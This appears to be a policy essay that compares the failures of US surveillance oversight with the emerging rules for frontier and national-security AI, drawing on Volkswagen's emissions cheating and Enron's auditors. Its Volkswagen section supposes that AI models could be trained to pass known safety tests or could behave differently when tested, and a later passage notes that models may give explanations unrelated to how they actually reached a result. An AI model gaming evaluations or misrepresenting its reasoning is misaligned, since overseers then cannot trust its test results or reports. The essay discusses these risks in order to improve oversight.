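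This advantage disappears once AI work becomes classified. If an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance found that Pentagon officials were tracking Americans with purchased data, the engineer could go to an inspector general or to Congress. But giving proof to a newspaper could lead to charges under the Espionage Act, which prosecutors used against Snowden.

### A privacy board for AI

An oversight body with access to classified systems and permission to publish would make such leaks less necessary. During Joe Biden's presidency, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed one modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Congress could either expand PCLOB or create a new board to cover all AI used in national security, which the federal government's ordinary AI rules exempted.

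The new board would review an AI system from the decision to use it to later changes. It could see the training data, the tests and the model itself, and could recommend that an agency stop using the system. Agencies would have to tell the board which AI systems they had or planned. All its members would work full time, whereas at PCLOB only the chair did.

Much of the proposal is about PCLOB's lack of resources. In 2023 the board had a budget of $12.3 million and ended the year with 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist. The government had spent an estimated $175 billion on counterterrorism in 2018, about 14,000 times the board's 2023 budget. Since its creation, PCLOB had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups. A board that small could not examine many AI systems, no matter how good its access was.

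The proposal also stresses independence, but it relies on the same six-year terms that did not protect PCLOB's members from being fired in January 2025. After the firings, the board could not open or close a project, according to The Record, so it could not have begun an inquiry into the Pentagon's use of language models. If the courts decide that a president may dismiss members of an advisory board at will, a new AI board could lose its quorum just as quickly, even with more staff and a larger budget.

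Congress could reduce that risk by putting the board in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is already there, and the president cannot fire its head. This would suit a board that only investigates and reports, since it would not need the power to give orders. But the board would probably have more trouble getting classified records than PCLOB, which could request them as part of the executive branch, because intelligence agencies have long resisted the Accountability Office's requests.

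Under PCLOB's rules, the proposed board would also have to ask the attorney general to subpoena the companies or anyone else outside the government. An attorney general who supported the program under review might refuse, and the board would then have to examine a model using only the documents held by the agency that uses it.

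## Where does the comparison between surveillance law and AI rules hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison is strongest where intelligence agencies use AI, and weaker for the companies that build it. Frontier developers report on their own conduct and write many of their own rules, much as the NSA and FBI did. But outsiders can test their products, several governments regulate them, and their employees rarely risk prison by talking to a reporter. In other ways, AI is harder to control than surveillance programs were, because models change faster and a single failure could do irreversible harm.

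In comments to PCLOB, EPIC (2024) wrote that the intelligence agencies' history of oversight failures suggests that their uses of AI "probably lack adequate oversight" too. One of its examples was the agencies' purchase of data from brokers. EPIC said a partly declassified report found that ODNI did not know how much data the agencies were buying, what kinds, or what they did with it.

EPIC was writing about government agencies and did not extend the argument to private companies. The fuller version below does, and it is a reconstruction, not any one critic's wording:

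1. Surveillance safeguards failed where breaches were secret, where the agencies reported on themselves, where they defined their own obligations, and where breaking a rule cost them nothing.
2. AI rules share those features.
3. AI rules will therefore fail in the same ways.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if those features caused the failures. The argument also leaves out much of what people disliked about PRISM. When the NSA collected the dentist's email from a foreign target's inbox, no safeguard failed, because Congress had allowed the collection.

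Brenner (2004), who was then the NSA's inspector general, thought the comparison with private business was fair. "Intelligence is a regulated industry," he wrote in *Information Oversight*, and he saw catching illegal eavesdropping as not very different from catching stockbrokers who put their own trades ahead of their customers'. He had a staff of more than 60 but relied mainly on a culture of compliance, because inspectors never find every violation. His essay described the surveillance court's warrants but not the collection that President Bush had secretly authorized outside that court, which the press exposed the next year. Brenner could not have revealed a classified program, but his readers got an incomplete picture of how the agency was behaving.

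### How badly did surveillance safeguards fail?

Defenders of Section 702 can point to the reported compliance rates for its targeting rules, which have stayed above 99.8 percent for years. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) said the rates continued to "flirt with perfection". PCLOB's staff concluded from them that the agencies were overwhelmingly not targeting Americans, even by mistake.

Another defense is that the system corrected itself. Glenn Gerstell, then the NSA's general counsel, called the 2011 dispute over upstream collection "an oversight success story" in a speech reproduced in *NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell Remarks on Section 702 Oversight* (Kahn, 2017). In his account, the court identified a problem and the NSA worked hard to explain its technology and fix its rules. This took seven months, from the government's letter in May to the court's approval of new rules in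 November, which is fairly quick for such a technical dispute. But his account begins with the court's 2011 review. By then the NSA had been collecting the bundles for years without telling the judges, so the system was much better at correcting a known problem than at finding one.

The targeting rates are good evidence that analysts seldom choose a forbidden target, but even a low rate can add up to a fair number of incidents. If the NSA had 300,000 selectors under collection, an incident rate of 0.18 percent would mean 540 incidents in six months, though some might only be late paperwork.

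The targeting rates also don't measure what happens to messages after collection. ODNI (2022) reports that in the second half of 2019, the NSA's incident rate for targeting was 0.14 percent, while the FBI's error rate for searches was 36.59 percent. An official could truthfully have reported near-perfect targeting while the FBI was getting more than a third of its searches wrong.

In the next six months, the FBI's error rate fell to 0.82 percent, but the pandemic had forced reviewers to postpone some of their visits. ODNI said it could not tell how much of the drop in recorded incidents was due to fewer violations and how much to the difficulty of finding them. According to ExecutiveGov, the FBI audited its field offices' searches only four times in a later pandemic period, compared with 27 times in 2019 and 29 in 2018. By 2021 auditors were again finding errors in about 9.4 percent of searches.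 The 0.82 and 9.4 percent figures may not be strictly comparable, but they make a lasting improvement in early 2020 unlikely.

The contrast between targeting and searching also weakens the argument's first premise. Targeting decisions were secret, and the agencies reported their own mistakes and were seldom punished, yet most of these decisions seem to have followed the rules. An important difference is that Justice Department lawyers reviewed every NSA targeting decision and the written reasons for it, but for years they saw only a sample of the FBI's searches, with no reasons attached. So secrecy and self-reporting do not guarantee failure, but they seem to do the most damage when no one outside the team examines a full record of its work.

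### Do AI rules share these features?

The match depends on whom the rules are meant to control.

| Feature | Agencies using Section 702 | Frontier developers | Agencies using AI in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are breaches secret? | Usually classified | Often confidential, but outsiders can test released models | Usually classified, and hard to reconstruct even with a clearance |
| Who reports them? | Mostly the agencies | Mostly the companies, though the EU can inspect | Mostly the agencies |
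| Who defines the obligations? | Congress, then government lawyers and a secret court | Legislators, then companies through frameworks they publish | Mostly the executive branch |
| What does a breach cost? | Rarely more than new rules or training | Small state fines, larger EU fines, lawsuits and lost customers | Probably little, judging by past surveillance |

Under Section 702, the executive branch wrote the procedures, carried out the surveillance and decided whether to prosecute anyone for breaking the law. A frontier AI developer has much less control over its regulators. EU officials can investigate OpenAI without exposing a failure of their own. The separation between regulator and developer is incomplete in the United States, where the government buys these companies' models and wants the companies to succeed.

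AI developers also have competitors, who can pay for access to a released model, test it and complain if its maker seems to have skipped expensive safety work, whereas nobody could buy access to PRISM. But rivals may prefer copying a lenient reading of a rule to challenging it, and the first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from a nonprofit. Rivals also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

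A violation is more likely to come to light when there are several regulators. A developer might persuade California that it had nothing to report and still have to answer questions from the European Commission. Its employees can also resign and speak publicly at much less legal risk than Edward Snowden took, though confidentiality agreements and valuable shares may keep many of them quiet.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI rules than for surveillance law. The surveillance court learned how upstream collection worked after three years, and the FBI took about as long to fix its search software after the court first found violations. An AI developer can release several models in that time, so a correction made at the same pace might apply to a product that nobody still used.

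The possible harms also differ. Most improper searches did limited damage to one person at a time, and the NSA could delete data it should not have collected, so even slow correction had some value. Frontier AI laws are partly about events that could kill dozens of people at once. A compliance rate of 99.8 percent may be respectable for choosing which email accounts to monitor, but it would be alarming for decisions that could cause such events. If a company makes 200 high-risk decisions, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 percent.

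Regulators may also know less about AI than the companies they supervise. *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, reports that the staff of a US national commission on AI met many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission finished its work in 2021, so officials have probably learned a lot since. But surveillance overseers had a similar disadvantage even though the technology they oversaw changed more slowly.

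### The failures nobody exposed

People have drawn lessons about surveillance mainly from failures that became public. This is selection bias, which arises when the cases people can study differ systematically from the ones they cannot.

Studying only reported failures can make rules look worse than they are, because safeguards that work rarely make the news. Suppose 20 of 100 rules failed, and that 18 of those 20 relied on self-reporting, as did 72 of the 80 that worked. Rules with and without self-reporting then failed at the same rate, one in five. Someone who read only about the failures would see that nine in ten relied on self-reporting and might wrongly blame it.

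American aviation is a counterexample. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become very safe. The arrangement probably works partly because airlines can't hide a crash, so regulators don't depend on the reports to learn of the worst failures.

Selection bias can also make rules look better than they are, because the most secret violations are the least likely to become public. The Cato Institute (2026) has been suing for FBI records of violations under Section 702. In one case, the FBI planned to release the first 128 pages on 15 August 2026, two months after the law was due to expire. Members of Congress could not use those records when they debated renewal in the spring.

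The best protection against this bias is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. A study of Local Law 144 did this when it checked 391 employers without waiting for a scandal, and it found that few had posted an audit. That result is better evidence of how often a weakly enforced AI rule has a visible effect than any number of famous failures, although it concerns small duties on ordinary employers. No comparable study covers frontier developers, and there are so few of them that one lapse would change the result considerably.

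### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Two corporate scandals suggest dangers that PRISM does not. Applying them to AI is an inference, since the investigators and lawmakers who dealt with the scandals were not thinking about language models.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software detected the published driving pattern that official laboratories used. It kept emissions within the legal limit during tests but let the car emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide on the road. Engineers later improved the software's test detection by adding a check of the steering wheel's angle.

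The Environmental Protection Agency retested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and its routine checks missed Volkswagen's cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study for a nonprofit published in March 2014. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion, on top of settlements worth $15.7 billion the year before.

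This was fraud, while most of the known surveillance violations came from misunderstandings and badly designed systems. PCLOB examined the narrower phone-records program that replaced bulk collection and found no "malfeasance or intentional abuse" by NSA staff. Training and clearer rules can help a confused agency, but they do little about a company that understands the rule and has a reason to evade it.

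Volkswagen's example suggests that some AI developers will build models to pass whatever test regulators announce. A company that knew the questions in a safety evaluation could train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. A model might also learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, which would make the deception harder to prove. Regulators would need to vary their tests and examine how models behave in ordinary use. The EU's AI Office could do this. California has no official test to cheat on, so a dishonest developer there could just publish a misleading report.

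Europe had also banned such software, but the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that national governments had failed to monitor and enforce the ban. Carmakers hired the firms that ran the official tests, and some tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. National investigations suggested that most diesel vehicles evaded the limits in some way. Even so, governments had not fined the manufacturers, ordered recalls or withdrawn approval from any model.

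Europe and the United States therefore had similar bans with very different results. The committee blamed a lack of political will, among other things. Another likely reason is that several European governments had large carmakers to protect, while Volkswagen was a foreign company in the United States. If so, having several jurisdictions is an advantage for AI rules. Most frontier developers are American, so European officials may be more willing to challenge them than American officials are. However, the unpaid fines against Clearview AI show that it is hard to enforce a law from abroad.

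### Auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had far better access to Enron than any outside critic had to PRISM, but it also had a reason not to upset Enron, which had paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

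Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The board's inspectors have continued to find problems. In 2023 they judged that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions in about 46 percent of the audits they examined. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors concentrate on risky ones. A poor audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong.

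PRISM shows the risk of relying on reviewers inside the government. Enron's collapse shows that an outside reviewer with full access can also fail if the company under review chooses and pays that reviewer. The White House Accord has this weakness, since the six companies hire their own auditors and no one inspects the auditors' work.

Financial auditors also apply detailed accounting standards, while AI auditors have no settled standard for how safe a frontier model must be. An honest auditor could therefore approve a weak safeguard because the company followed its own plan. A better audit system would need common standards as well as independent auditors, and accounting standards took decades to develop.

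### Secret agencies and opaque systems

Most of the differences that favor AI rules disappear when an intelligence agency uses the model. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks, of the University of Virginia, explains that classification hides the agencies' actions from the public, and that the workings of an AI system can be hidden even from the officials who use it.

Suppose the NSA used a model to look for the arms broker's accomplices, and it gave the American dentist a high score. A government lawyer could ask a human analyst why he had picked out the dentist, but the model might produce no explanation, or a plausible one that had little to do with how it computed the score. The lawyer would also have trouble finding out whether the model had been trained on data that the government had collected illegally, particularly if a contractor had trained it.

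Deeks argues that this shifts power from lawyers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system should favor and may have no legal training. She says it also creates "double unaccountability", in which outsiders may not know which agency made a decision, and even insiders may not know whether to blame a mistake on the data, the supplier or the official who trusted the result. She does not assume that officials act in bad faith, and Berman's account of surveillance violations suggests that good faith would not be enough to prevent violations.

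Deeks bases her argument directly on the surveillance record. Officials misunderstood how the NSA's tools worked and misinformed the surveillance court about them, even though those tools did not use AI. She expects such mistakes to become common once the tools use neural networks. Her inference is stronger than one from the NSA to a private company, because the same agencies would be explaining more complicated technology to the same court.

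One worrying example is SKYNET, which EPIC describes as a program that used machine learning to search for terrorists in the phone records of millions of people in Pakistan. A data scientist who reviewed the public information called its algorithm "ridiculously optimistic". EPIC says it is unclear whether the program helped human analysts or replaced their judgment, and whether innocent people died because of it.

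The comparison is less certain for record-keeping. If the agencies logged every query to a model and every answer, reviewers would have a fuller record than they had of the FBI's early searches, though it would show what the model did but not necessarily why.

Deeks mostly recommends new procedures because she thinks people can agree on these more easily than on outright bans. One proposed statute, modeled on the law on covert action, would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security, according to Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She doubts that international agreements would achieve much, because countries would struggle to enforce them.

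Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, supports more reporting to Congress but sees a practical difficulty. Laws on covert action are designed for separate operations that officials can describe one at a time. A model that helps analysts or commanders may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to specify which ones officials should report.

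Deeks also hopes that foreign allies, state governments and technology companies can restrain the agencies, because the government sometimes needs their information or services. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center doubts that technology companies will do so when they are pushing to sell AI for national security. The events of 2026 gave both views some support. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance, but the Pentagon had another supplier on the day Trump banned the company.

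Deeks and Patel also disagree about the surveillance court. Deeks expects its judges to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government relies on AI in an application to monitor someone. Patel is less sure they will and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose this information. She also sees the court's regular reviews of Section 702 as a chance to regulate AI in that program. If the government told the judges it was using a model, they could refuse to approve the program until they understood how the model chose targets or searched Americans' messages.
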